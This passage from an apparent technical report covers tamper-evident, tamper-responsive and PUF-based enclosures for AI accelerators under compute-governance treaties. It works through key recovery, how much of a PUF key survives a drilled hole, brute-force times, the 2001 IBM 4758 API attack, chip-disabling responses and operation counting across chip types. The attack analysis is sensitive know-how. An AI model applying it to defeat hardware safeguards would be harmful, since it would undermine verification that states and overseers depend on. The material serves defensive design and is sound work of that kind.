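O'Gara and colleagues expect an inspector to notice quickly and cheaply when someone has opened a tamper-evident enclosure, though the enclosure itself does nothing in response. It therefore suits claims about past use. If a data centre has produced a year's worth of certificates and an inspector then finds every enclosure intact, nobody has extracted a signing key and the certificates remain valid. If the inspector finds 40 enclosures open, the verifier can discard their certificates and treat those accelerators as unaccounted for. Petrie and Aarne expect this kind to be the quickest to build, since it probably needs neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism.

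A tamper-evident enclosure can't support a binding promise about the future. A state that has promised not to exceed a training limit for ten years could open all its enclosures on the day it left the agreement, and the inspector's report would come too late. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends tamper evidence only where inspectors have access and nobody needs to stop misuse immediately. A binding promise requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, which needs sensors, a power supply that keeps them running, and a mechanism that disables the accelerator.

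The third kind uses a physical unclonable function (PUF), which turns random manufacturing variation into a secret key. The device recomputes this key from measurements of the enclosure each time it starts, rather than storing it. A hole in the wall changes the measurements, so the device can no longer recover the key, even if it had no power when the attacker made the hole.

Petrie and Aarne describe the PUF enclosure as a mixture of the other two. Without its key, the device cannot sign certificates, so a remote verifier can tell that something has happened without sending an inspector. The accelerator may still work, though, unless the designer uses the key to encrypt something it needs to run, such as its firmware or the finely tuned settings of its circuits. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated attacker, who would need to obtain the firmware only once to unlock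 every device, perhaps from a rogue employee of the manufacturer.

| Enclosure | What a breach does | Promise it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | Leaves traces for an inspector | Claims about past use, if inspectors can visit |
| PUF-based | Destroys the signing key | Claims about past use, with fewer visits; future use only if the accelerator cannot run without the key |
| Tamper-responsive | Triggers erasure or disablement | Claims about past use and binding promises about future use |

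A device that stops signing may simply have broken down. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate any accelerator that misses one.

### Seals and surface patterns

The simplest tamper-evident device is a seal across the joint of a lid. It is useful only if the owner can't replace it with an identical one. Serial numbers are easy to copy, so better seals have a random pattern that nobody knows how to reproduce, such as reflective flakes in clear resin. The inspector photographs the pattern when closing the enclosure and compares it with a new photograph at the next visit. Lighting the seal from several directions makes forgery harder, because each flake reflects at its own angle and a flat printed copy would not reproduce those reflections. Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering for US nuclear weapons, developed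 a tag of this kind for arms control. The enclosure's own surface can serve the same purpose if it is irregular enough, like a weld or a rough casting.

A pattern reveals tampering only in the area it covers. Even a perfect seal on the lid would not reveal a hole drilled through the back, so either the pattern must cover the whole enclosure or the inspector must check the rest another way. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing both seals and round-the-clock video from the monitoring of nuclear material, and they note that data centres usually have cameras already. Attackers have defeated some older seals, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

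### Meshes

An enclosure that responds by itself needs a sensor that can detect a hole anywhere in the wall. The usual choice is a mesh, a fine conductor folded back and forth until it covers the surface. A circuit inside the enclosure measures its resistance,

*R* = *ρL* / (*wt*),

where *ρ* is the resistivity of the metal and *L*, *w* and *t* are the length, width and thickness of the track. If a drill cuts the track, current stops and the alarm goes off. A more careful attacker might first connect two points of the track with a wire and then cut between them. The circuit stays closed, but the current now takes a shortcut, so *L* and therefore *R* go down.

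Whether the sensor detects this depends on how much drift it has to tolerate. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius. A sensor that tolerates a 25-degree swing must therefore tolerate resistance changes of about 10%, so a shortcut past a tenth of the track could go undetected. Designers can avoid most of this problem by comparing two neighbouring tracks, which warm up together.

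A capacitive mesh has two layers of electrodes with an insulator between them. Wherever an electrode in one layer crosses one in the other, the two form a small capacitor, whose capacitance is roughly

*C* = *εA* / *d*,

where *A* is the area of overlap, *d* the distance between the layers and *ε* a property of the insulator. A hole removes metal and insulation and so changes *C*. No two crossings come out of the factory exactly alike, which is why a capacitive mesh can also serve as a PUF.

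Neither mesh detects every kind of attack. Petrie and Aarne would add sensors for radiation, laser light, voltage glitches, temperature and how fast the temperature changes. They would also spread the sensors out and let each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker has no single alarm circuit to disable.

### Radio and light

A radio sensor monitors the space inside the enclosure instead of its wall. One antenna transmits and another receives. The signal reaches the receiver along many paths, because it bounces off the walls and components, and the paths add up to

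*H*(*f*) = Σ *a*ₖ e^(−2πi*f* *τ*ₖ),

where *H*(*f*) is the response at frequency *f*, and *a*ₖ and *τ*ₖ are the strength and delay of the *k*th path. An object that enters the enclosure blocks some paths and creates others. The method can be very sensitive. At 5 gigahertz a radio wave is 6 cm long, so lengthening a path by one millimetre turns its phase by 6 degrees.

Because this method doesn't need an unbroken wall, it might suit an enclosure with openings for air. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metallised foam and using the radio to check that the foam keeps its shape. They caution that the prototype they cite had been tested only with metal probes. Glass and plastic reflect radio waves less strongly than metal, so probes made of them would be harder to detect. The radio response also changes without tampering, such as when a fan turns or a part expands as it warms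 up, and both may be common in an accelerator's enclosure.

Enclosures can also use light to detect tampering. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that covers a circuit board with a waveguide, a transparent polymer layer that guides light sideways. Light-emitting diodes shine into the layer, and sensors record the pattern that comes out, which depends on irregularities in the polymer. Cutting the layer changes the pattern. However, the layer protects only the top of the board, so an attacker could come from below.

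Other designs work at a smaller scale. A coating PUF is a layer containing randomly placed particles, spread directly over a chip. The chip measures the coating's capacitance from underneath. A hardware canary is a cage of wires around a circuit, with small computing elements at the corners. The circuit sends a challenge through the cage and checks the answer, which will be wrong if someone has cut or rerouted a wire. An algorithm generates the cage's layout, so a canary, unlike a PUF, doesn't depend on random variation for its security.

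### How a cover becomes a key

Garb and colleagues study a capacitive envelope, 18.5 by 9 cm and about 0.3 mm thick, that wraps around a circuit board, and a related cover that protects one side. Most of their measurements come from the cover. The mesh has two layers of 16 copper electrodes each, which cross at 256 points. The absolute capacitances mostly reflect the copper thickness of that production run, so they make poor secrets. The circuit therefore pairs up the 16 electrodes of one layer and measures the difference in capacitance between the two electrodes of each pair against each electrode of the other layer, which gives 8 × 16 = 128 values, or cells. Measuring all of them takes about 50 milliseconds.

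Across 115 covers, these differences had a standard deviation of 30 femtofarads (a femtofarad is 10⁻¹⁵ farads). When the circuit measured the same cover 200 times, the noise had a standard deviation of 1.7 femtofarads. The variation between covers is about 17 times the noise, which is enough to sort each reading into one of several levels.

This sorting is called quantisation. With eight levels, each cell supplies three bits. Designers often choose the boundaries so that a reading is equally likely to fall into any level, which makes the result as hard to guess as possible. A little noise can push a reading near a boundary into the next level, so when the manufacturer first measures the cover (enrolment), the device stores a hint about where each reading lay within its level.

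A careless hint gives away the secret. Levels at the edges of the distribution are wider than those in the middle, so a large distance from the centre of a level suggests an outer level. Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, use a hint without this flaw:

*w* = (*F*(*x*) − *F*(*q*)) / *p*.

Here *x* is the reading, *q* the lower boundary of its level, *p* the probability of falling into that level, and *F*(*x*) the probability that a random cell reads below *x*. A value of 0.25 means the reading lies a quarter of the way through its level, measured by probability. This value is equally likely whichever level the reading falls into, so an attacker who reads it learns nothing about which level is correct.

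Some cells will still come out wrong, and an error-correcting code has to repair them. Such a code turns a secret into a longer string of symbols, called a codeword, with enough redundancy that a decoder can recover the secret even if some symbols are wrong. At enrolment the device picks a random secret, encodes it as a codeword *c* and adds the cover's quantised readings *s*. It stores the sum, known as helper data:

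*h* = *c* + *s*.

At each later start it measures the cover again, gets *s*′, and subtracts:

*h* − *s*′ = *c* + (*s* − *s*′).

If the cover has not changed, the bracket is nearly all zeros and the decoder recovers *c*, and from it the secret. For example, suppose a cell has levels 0 to 7, with sums wrapping around after 7, and that its enrolled level was 5 and the codeword symbol was 6. The helper value is 11, which wraps around to 3. If the cell reads 5 at the next start, 3 − 5 wraps around to 6, the original symbol. If noise makes it read 4, the result is 7, which the decoder can correct using the other cells. If a drill has destroyed the cell and it reads at random, the result is random too.

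The recovered secret decrypts the device's other keys. If decryption fails, the device raises an alarm and erases its secrets. Because the secret is a random number and only the helper data depend on the cover, engineers can enrol a new secret later, for example after the device ships.

The code has to correct harmless changes without repairing the damage from an attack, and the two can look alike. When Garb and colleagues heated a cover from 20 to 60 °C, the capacitance of most cells changed by up to about 9 femtofarads and that of the worst by 20, far more than the noise. Their final design works between 5 and 35 °C, which suits the security modules that banks keep in server rooms. A cover close to an accelerator that gives off a kilowatt of heat would probably need a wider range or better temperature compensation.

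### How much of the key survives a drilled hole

The tested cover is meant to detect holes 250 to 300 micrometres across. Narrower holes need other defences, such as a casing too thick for a fine probe to reach through. A 300-micrometre drill destroys one electrode in each layer. Losing the electrode in the unpaired layer ruins 8 cells, one for each pair it was measured against, and losing the one in the paired layer ruins 16. One cell is in both groups, so the drill ruins 8 + 16 − 1 = 23 of the 128 cells, or 18%.

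Maringer and Hiller consider an attacker who drills into the enclosure while the device is off and taps the wire between the measuring circuit and the part that computes the key. When the device next starts, the attacker sees the values of the 105 intact cells before the device detects the damage and locks up. The key is then protected only by the 69 bits the attacker still has to guess, three for each of the 23 destroyed cells.

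Maringer and Hiller show that a 306-bit secret can't provide the 100-bit security level that Garb and colleagues claimed for it. The attacker lacks at most 69 bits, and the redundancy in the error-correcting code reveals some of those. Maringer and Hiller also prove that reaching 100 bits would take at least 389 cells, about three times as many as the cover has. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency recommends at least 120 bits.

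The shortfall is especially serious here because the attacker may own a data centre. Assuming each accelerator could test ten billion guesses a second, 10,000 of them would try 2^69 guesses in about 68 days. At 100 bits, the same cluster would need around 400 million years.

For a very large number of cells, Maringer and Hiller find that the secret bits per cell approach

*p* × *I*,

where *p* is now the fraction of cells the hole destroys and *I* is the information that a fresh reading gives about the enrolled level. With eight equally likely levels *I* is about 2.98 bits, so an 18% loss leaves 0.54 secret bits per cell. For a realistic number of cells *n*, the rate they can guarantee is lower, approximately

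*pI* − √(*V*₁/*n*) Q⁻¹(*ε*) − √(*V*₂/*n*) Q⁻¹(*δ*).

The two subtracted terms allow for the required reliability and secrecy. *ε* is the chance that an intact cover gives the wrong key, and *δ* limits how much the attacker can learn, at 2⁻¹²⁸ for 128-bit security. *V*₁ and *V*₂ measure how much the information varies from cell to cell, for the device and for the attacker. Q⁻¹ is a standard statistical function that grows as the permitted probability shrinks. Adding cells reduces both terms, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of cells.

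The following figures are for 128-bit security and one failure in a million starts. No scheme of this kind can work below the minimum. The last column gives a number of cells known to be enough.

| Cells destroyed | Levels per cell | Minimum number of cells | Enough cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 2 | 1,038 | 1,938 |
| 18% | 4 | 606 | 1,399 |
| 18% | 8 | 459 | 1,508 |
| 18% | 16 | 420 | 2,194 |
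| 10% | 4 | 1,117 | 2,664 |
| 10% | 8 | 850 | 3,178 |

When a hole does less damage, the attacker loses less of the reading, so the cover needs more cells. The existing cover has about a tenth of the 1,399 cells known to be enough.

Making the cover bigger would help less than one might expect, because the same hole would destroy a smaller share of the cells. With twice as many electrodes of the same width in each layer, the cover would have 512 cells, but the hole would still cut only one electrode per layer and destroy 16 + 32 − 1 = 47 cells, or 9%. Even if a hole destroys 10% of the cells, a cover with eight levels needs at least 850 cells. This matters for accelerators, whose boards and trays are much larger than the envelope. Finer electrodes would work better, because one drill would cut several of them, and Maringer and Hiller think they can be made fine enough.

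They also analyse a stronger attacker, who connects directly to the electrodes and can measure them as often and as precisely as desired. This attack requires more holes, so they assume it destroys 36% of the cells, though they admit they have no firm basis for this figure. With four levels, 1,399 cells are still enough, but with 32 equally likely levels even 20,000 are too few, because the attacker's perfect measurements can distinguish levels that the device's own noisy circuit can't. Coarse levels are therefore safer, as well as cheaper to build.

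### Limits of PUFs and batteries

A PUF protects the key best when the device is off. Once the device starts, the key passes along wires and sits in registers, where an attacker might read it with a very fine probe or by bouncing a laser off the working circuit. Petrie and Aarne consider using a "strong" PUF, which has enough randomness to produce many different keys, so that the device need not keep reading out the same information. But this doesn't remove the problem, because data encrypted under one key must be decrypted with that same key. The better defence is to design the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the PUF.

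PUFs are also slow. Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the key may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. Garb and colleagues' circuit needs 50 milliseconds just to measure the cover, and even that would give a fast attack time to succeed. O'Gara and colleagues therefore describe a design that derives the key at start-up, then uses the same sensing circuit as a continuous alarm. If the alarm detects a breach, it deletes the key and any decrypted data.

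Enclosures that rely entirely on active sensing need a battery whenever mains power is off, including during shipment from the factory. Garb and colleagues list shorter device life and greater sensitivity to the environment among the drawbacks. In the design in Petrie and colleagues' interim report, a dead battery triggers the tamper response, since otherwise an attacker could wait for the battery to run down. An old battery could therefore destroy a working accelerator. Mounting the battery outside the enclosure makes it replaceable. O'Gara and colleagues suggest powering accelerators throughout shipment, much as refrigerated goods are kept cold in transit.

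### FIPS 140 and the modules that meet it

The main yardstick for this kind of hardware is FIPS 140, the US government's standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys. Its current version is FIPS 140-3. It has four levels, whose physical requirements are roughly as follows:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show evidence of tampering |
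| 3 | A strong enclosure, with circuits that erase the keys if someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | A complete envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys at once, plus protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

Level 2 is thus a tamper-evident enclosure, and level 4 a tamper-responsive one. The standard requires a tamper-responsive device to erase its secrets, but not to stop working permanently, because a bank whose security module has been stolen cares about the keys, not the module. A level 4 certificate is good evidence that an enclosure can detect a breach, but not that it could enforce a state's promise about future computing.

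Petrie and Aarne counted only four level 4 products in April 2025, all sold by IBM or by Private Machines, a smaller American company. NIST set September 2026 as the date for moving certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 to its historical list, so buyers now need to check that a level 4 certificate refers to FIPS 140-3. Neither IBM nor Private Machines publishes much about how its enclosures work. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of these devices, but they think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures. They can't say how much doing so would cost per device, which is what a treaty negotiator would most want to know.

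In the best-known attack of this kind, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge broke an older IBM coprocessor, the 4758, in 2001 without touching its enclosure. They used the banking software that IBM supplied with the device, combining permitted commands in a way its designers had not foreseen. This made the device export its secret keys encrypted under a much weaker key, which they could find by trying all the possibilities on cheap hardware. The 4758's level 4 certificate covered the hardware and start-up code but not the banking software, which IBM later corrected.

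Even the best enclosure does not protect against attacks that exploit a badly designed command. A guarantee processor would be exposed to the same kind of attack, since it has to accept declarations, licences and updates from an owner who may be hostile.

Existing level 4 enclosures would also need considerable changes before they could hold an accelerator. Petrie and colleagues' interim report lists three ways accelerators differ from the coprocessors these enclosures now protect: they give off far more heat, have more connections and more delicate ones, and get hot enough to upset the sensors' calibration. The report proposes a modified FIPS process to certify the result.

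### Disabling the accelerator

When the sensors detect a breach, the enclosure's mildest response is to erase keys, which commercial security modules already do. If the accelerator needs one of those keys to start, erasing it also disables the accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues suggest also deleting the calibration values of the chip's input and output circuits. Both methods leave the silicon intact, so an owner who obtains the missing data elsewhere can use the chip again.

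Capacitors could permanently damage the chip by sending an excessive voltage through critical parts of it. Petrie and Aarne regard this as a good option for retrofits because it needs only a simple circuit beside the chip. Capacitors slowly lose their charge, though, so an accelerator in storage would still need a battery.

Antifuses require much more preparation because they have to be part of the circuit design and can't be added to a finished chip. Unlike an ordinary fuse, an antifuse starts out disconnected, and a high voltage makes it conduct permanently. Designers could spread thousands or millions of them across the die and build its multiplication circuits so that they stop working if the antifuses are set. An attacker would then have to repair the damage in many places. The interim report leaves open whether an automated focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and deposits material at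 microscopic scale, could do this quickly.

The remaining approach is to destroy the chip physically, for example with nanothermite, as the original flexHEG memo proposed. Engineers could add the nanothermite during packaging, without changing the die. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) reports tests of physical destruction that destroyed some chips and left others intact.

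| Response | Change to the compute die | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Erase keys or settings | None, if the chip already needs them to run | The owner may obtain the missing data elsewhere |
| Over-voltage | None | Needs stored energy even when the device is unplugged |
| Antifuses | Extensive redesign | Impossible to retrofit; may be repairable |
| Physical destruction | None | Safety hazards and harder manufacturing |

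The options that work with existing chips are therefore either reversible or destructive in a way that data-centre staff may not want near them. Antifuses avoid both problems but would require a new generation of chips.

### False alarms

False alarms are expensive when they permanently disable the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a false-alarm rate that seems negligible for one chip can disrupt a cluster of thousands. If each enclosure gave one false alarm a century, a data centre with 10,000 of them would have about two a week. If each alarm destroyed an accelerator, the data centre would lose 1% of its accelerators every year, and each loss could interrupt a training run on thousands of others.

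Noise in a PUF is the easier part of the problem. If one restart in a million gave a wrong key, 10,000 enclosures that restart daily would produce three or four wrong keys a year. Maringer and Hiller's figures suggest that reducing the rate to one in a billion takes almost no extra cells. With four levels and an 18% loss, the number of cells known to be enough rises from 1,399 to 1,400. Their model covers random measurement noise but not changes in temperature and humidity, which are more likely to cause trouble in practice.

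Active sensors involve a harder trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. Suppose an enclosure has ten sensors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm in a given period. If any one of them can trigger the response, as Petrie and Aarne propose, the enclosure has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. If two must agree, the chance falls to about 1 in 2 million, but an attack that disturbs only one sensor would not trigger the response. These figures assume that the sensors fail independently, but a broken cooling pump would heat all ten at once.

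The interim report requires that nobody be able to trigger the tamper response maliciously on a large scale. Otherwise, a rival or other saboteur who could overheat a hall full of accelerators might make the enclosures destroy them.

These risks are much smaller if the parties want only verification, because the enclosure can then erase its signing key and leave the accelerator intact. After a false alarm, an inspector checks the hardware and enrols a new key, so the owner loses some time but no chips.

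## Whether a board-level design works for any kind of compute chip

The guarantee processor and the enclosure both sit outside the compute die, so they might work with any die. A treaty would need something close to that, because it would have to cover Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's accelerators from the start, and later perhaps chips that compute with analog currents or with light. The variety of chips is growing, and O'Gara and colleagues point to chip projects at Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

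Written out in full, the case for a design that is indifferent to the compute substrate (the kind of hardware that does the computing) has four premises:

1. Every useful accelerator exchanges digital data with the outside.
2. Engineers can route all of that traffic through one interlock.
3. The parties can state the rule they want to check in terms of that traffic.
4. A manufacturer can enclose the device without spoiling it.

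If all four hold, one guarantee processor can check the same rule on any accelerator. Petrie and Aarne claim less than this, saying only that they expect an interlock to reduce the need to understand or trust the inside of an accelerator.

Exceptions to the premise about digital data are hard to find. Models and training data arrive as files, and the results go back to ordinary computers, so even a chip that computes with light has converters somewhere. If one photonic chip took light directly from another, designers could draw the boundary around both. Whether all the traffic can pass through one interlock depends on the wiring, and optical links built into the chip's package are the hardest case. Whether a device remains usable inside an enclosure depends mostly on heat, size and repairs, and wafer-scale systems are among the hardest to enclose.

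These three premises would fail only on unusual hardware. The premise about the rule can fail even on an ordinary GPU, because it depends on what the parties want to check, and many of the things they are likely to want to check never appear in the traffic.

### What an interlock can do without looking inside

Computer scientists were working on sealed enclosures with a security controller before anyone proposed flexHEG. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) describes a controller on the PCIe connections between a server and its accelerators. It encrypts data, provides attestation to the data's owner and can divide the accelerators into separate groups. The partial prototype used an FPGA as the controller, and its Nvidia GPUs needed no changes. According to *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore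 IPUs* (2022), the design puts all this in a tamper-resistant chassis.

*ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea on more varied hardware. Its controller, also an FPGA, sits between one accelerator and the PCIe bus. PCIe carries everything in packets, each with a header that gives its type, sender, recipient and memory address. The controller drops packets that its rules don't allow and encrypts, decrypts or checks the others as required. It worked with three Nvidia GPUs, a Tenstorrent accelerator and one from the Chinese company Enflame, without changes to their drivers or the applications. Language models ran 0.05% to 5.67% slower.

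This is good evidence that one external device can suit chips from several makers. Six months later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) raised the concern that nobody had studied how much performance is lost when a guarantee processor sits between a chip and the outside world. The evidence partly answers that concern, but it covers only PCIe, and an H100's NVLink carries seven times as much data.

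The experiment also assumed a different adversary from a flexHEG's. Wang and colleagues protect a customer's data from whoever runs the server, while a flexHEG has to guard against the owner, who chooses the computation. They assume that the accelerator's firmware is trustworthy, and their controller doesn't check what the accelerator computes.

*TeeM3* (Asmussen, Haas and colleagues, 2026) applies the same separation within a single chip. The chip is divided into tiles, each containing a processor core, an accelerator or a block of memory, with a small hardware unit between each tile and the network that connects them. When a tile requests access to protected memory, the unit compares the tile's ID with a list of permitted owners. A lock prevents the operating system from redirecting a tile's connections unless the tile permits it. The design does not depend on the kind of processor in the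 tile. However, everything inside a protected tile has to be trustworthy. The prototype runs at 80 to 100 megahertz, so it supports the logic of the approach but provides little evidence about whether it would work at data-centre speeds.

Several flexHEG guarantees have this form. The guarantee processors control the session keys, so they can limit which devices exchange data. They can also encrypt a model's weights so that only approved devices can read them, and record where the weights have gone. Petrie and colleagues also propose estimating a device's location from how quickly it answers a server in a known place, which requires only that the device can prove its identity.

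A licence also works on any kind of compute chip, because an interlock can withhold data from an unlicensed accelerator. Petrie and colleagues note that an expiring licence is the only reliable kind of remote off switch, since an owner could block a shutdown signal.

These guarantees still have weaknesses. Network cards and switches have information only about devices directly connected to them, so the guarantee processors have to combine their records to determine the size of a cluster. O'Gara and colleagues also expect limits on cluster size to become less effective as developers get better at training over slow connections between separate sites, but they expect licences and location checks to be less affected.

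### Why many rules depend on the inside

Most proposed rules for AI training concern the computation itself: how many operations went into a model, what architecture it has, or whether the developer used reinforcement learning. A safety test also requires checking the computation, because the verifier needs to know that the accelerator ran the declared model and not a safer one.

Recomputing samples at the interlock takes little computation for a single matrix multiplication. Suppose two square matrices with *n* = 8,192 rows go through the interlock and their product comes out. Computing the whole product takes 2*n*³ operations, about 1.1 trillion, but recomputing one entry takes 2*n*, or 16,384.

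If the accelerator multiplies that product by a third matrix before sending anything out, the guarantee processor must compute a full row of the intermediate product before it can recompute one entry of the final result. That takes about 2*n*² operations (134 million), roughly 8,000 times as many as before.

Training is harder to check because each entry in a weight matrix's update sums contributions from every piece of text in the batch, so recomputing one entry means repeating most of the training step. A guarantee processor with 1/192 of the accelerator's speed could repeat about one step in 192. It would also need a copy of the weights from the start of that step, which normally stay in the accelerator's memory.

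The guarantee processor needs the intermediate results so that its checks take little compute. It can read them from HBM, which requires knowing where the chip stores them and when they change. Alternatively, the developer can send them out through the interlock, but an H100 exchanges data with its HBM more than 20 times faster than it can send data over PCIe.

A good defense of the indifference argument is that secret computation is useless to the owner unless the results get out, and the interlock can stop any output that doesn't match a declared computation, so nobody would need to monitor the inside. This defense works when the declaration fully determines the output. It works less well for a language model that generates words partly at random, because the owner could hide information in the word choices, though declaring the random numbers in advance would prevent this. It also requires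 enough checking to make a false output risky, which is expensive for the reasons above.

Workloads can be classified by outward signs, such as power use, without rerunning them. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against owners who disguise their workloads. They would probably also need new training data for each substrate, since a photonic chip and a GPU running the same model would draw power in different patterns.

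Even a complete list of approved instructions may not stop an attacker from leaking data. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes composition attacks, which do this by combining individually authorised operations. It cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that attests to the whole sequence of tasks. Ascend-CC does this in the accelerator's firmware, so the solution applies to only one type of chip.

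### Counting operations across many accelerators

Petrie and Aarne's most detailed example is counting the operations used to train a model on many accelerators. The obvious method, in which each accelerator keeps a running total and adds the totals it receives, can count the same operations twice. In their example, accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends its result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends the result back with a total of 3,000. A adds that to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000, although the two accelerators have done only 3,000 operations.

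The remedy is to keep a separate count for each accelerator. When a message arrives, the interlock compares its log *L* with the log *M* in the message and keeps the larger count for every source *s*:

*L*(*s*) ← max(*L*(*s*), *M*(*s*)).

The total is the sum of *L*(*s*) over all sources. In the example, B's message contains the entries A = 2,000 and B = 1,000. A already has 2,000 for itself, so it adds only B's entry and gets 3,000. If A had done another 500 operations while waiting, its own entry would be 2,500, which is larger than the 2,000 in the message, and the total would be 3,500.

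The full procedure has more steps, and some of them depend on the chip:

| Step | Dependence on the chip |
|---|---|
| Switch the accelerator off and on to erase stored data | Yes: some kinds of memory keep their contents without power |
| Create a session ID and set its count to zero | None |
| Count the accelerator's own operations | Yes: this needs a meter suited to the chip |
| Attach the log to all data sent to other accelerators | The method is the same, but the cost depends on the links |
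| Merge the logs in incoming data | None |
| Allow for operations done while an output is still leaving | Yes: a faster chip needs a larger allowance |
| Record a hash of any data from outside the cluster | None |
| Sign the final log | None |

The allowance is needed because the log leaves before the data, so an accelerator could do more operations after sending the log and put the results in the last part of the output. The sender therefore adds a fixed number of operations to the log in advance, and the interlock stops the output if the accelerator exceeds that number.

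The hashes are there to catch earlier results disguised as training data. Either an auditor confirms where the data came from, or the interlock accepts the data only after a long delay. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer who wanted to reach 10^27 would need ten runs with nine delays between them, which is at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten delays and get 30.)

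Each log entry is about 28 bytes, so a log covering a million accelerators is about 28 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. But chips in the same rack also send each other much smaller messages. At NVLink's full speed, a one-megabyte message takes about a microsecond, and the log would take about 30 microseconds. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining the counts for groups of accelerators to make the log smaller. Sending only the entries that have changed would also reduce the amount of data.

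The bigger difficulty is counting the accelerator's own operations. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock has an up-to-date count, and suggest getting it from performance counters, kernels or power use. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development. The existing counters are the cheapest option but the weakest against a hostile owner, because manufacturers designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them.

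O'Gara and colleagues list seven quantities that a meter could track: uses of the floating-point and integer units, transfers over memory, interconnect and PCIe, energy, and clock cycles. A meter for floating-point units has nothing to measure on a chip that multiplies with analog currents. Energy can be measured on any chip, but the number of operations per joule varies between chips. If an analog chip did ten times as many operations per joule as a GPU, a power meter calibrated on GPUs would report a tenth of its operations, and a limit of 10^26 operations would in practice allow 10^27.

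One crude method that works on any chip is to multiply its peak rate by the time it has been switched on. If the peak rate is right, this never undercounts the chip's operations, but the total includes operations that the chip could have done and didn't.

### Five kinds of chip

Much of the published work on flexHEGs assumes that the chip has the features of a GPU: performance counters, a stream of kernels and readable HBM. Even with GPUs, the manufacturer's cooperation matters, since Nvidia controls its chips' firmware.

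A TPU does similar arithmetic to a GPU but has different connections. Google links each TPU directly to four or six neighbours in a grid, depending on the generation, and each chip forwards data meant for others. An interlock on each chip would have to cover all these links and the connection to the host CPU. Google's compiler can turn a whole training step into one large program, so a log of instructions would contain a few big programs instead of a stream of small kernels. Wang and colleagues note that commercial GPUs usually have a memory-management unit on board and TPUs don't, so software controls access to TPU memory differently.

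Some accelerators, such as Graphcore's IPU and Groq's first inference chip (which has about 230 megabytes of memory), have no HBM and keep their working data in memory on the compute die. These chips cannot use a guarantee processor built into HBM, and outsiders can read their memory only if the chip's designer has provided a way to do so.

A model with 70 billion one-byte weights would need more than 300 of Groq's chips, and intermediate results would constantly pass between them. Interlocks on individual chips could therefore monitor more of the computation than they could on a GPU. An interlock that covers a whole rack would not have this advantage. A chipmaker can also build protection into the chip itself, as *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* demonstrates, but that is a feature of one company's chip rather than of a board-level design.

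Parts I and II of the flexHEG report don't discuss analog or photonic chips, so the case for them has to rest on how such chips work. An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance *G* of a tiny device in a grid. The inputs are voltages *V* on the rows, and the current from column *j* is

*I*ⱼ = Σᵢ *G*ᵢⱼ*V*ᵢ.

The grid multiplies a whole matrix by a vector in one step, and converters turn the currents into digital numbers. A 512 × 512 grid does 262,144 multiplications in each step, whether or not the workload needs them all. A meter could count steps and multiply by the size of the grid, but it couldn't count individual operations.

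Noise is a harder problem. The currents vary slightly each time and the conductances drift, so even a correctly computed result rarely matches a digital recomputation exactly. If each output has 256 possible levels and the guarantee processor accepts an error of 1% of the full range either way, five levels would pass, and a dishonest owner could choose among them to hide about 2.3 bits in every output. Statistical tests might reveal this, because real noise follows a characteristic pattern, but someone would have to measure that pattern for each design and perhaps for each chip as it ages.

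Many analog designs also use memory that keeps its contents without power. Petrie and Aarne's count begins by switching the chip off and on, which would leave the old weights in this kind of memory. The guarantee processor would have to overwrite them and check that it had succeeded.

A photonic core multiplies by sending light through a network of adjustable optical components, while the electronics around it usually store the data and do the other arithmetic. The core is also subject to noise. It can send several colours of light through the same components at once, each doing a separate multiplication, so a meter that counted steps would have to multiply its count by the number of colours.

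The following table assumes that every link passes through an interlock and that the enclosure holds.

| Guarantee | GPU | TPU | On-chip memory only | Analog in-memory | Photonic core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which devices exchange data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if data cross the boundary in digital form |
| Encrypted outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
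| Licences and on/off control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ceiling on operations | From peak rate | From peak rate | From peak rate | From grid size and step rate | Also needs the number of colours |
| Actual operation count | Counters or kernels | Counters or compiled programs | Needs the maker's meter | No direct equivalent | No direct equivalent for the optical part |
| Log of instructions | Kernels | Compiled programs | Format depends on the maker | Must include the stored weights | Must include the optical settings |
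| Recomputed samples | Small tolerance for rounding | Small tolerance for rounding | Small tolerance for rounding | Larger tolerance for noise | Larger tolerance for noise |
| Memory snapshot | HBM | HBM, by a different route | Only if the chip allows it | Stored weights are approximate | Electronic memory, but optical settings are approximate |

The first three rows barely change from one chip to the next. In the last four, each chip needs its own solution.

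### Would a common format solve the problem?

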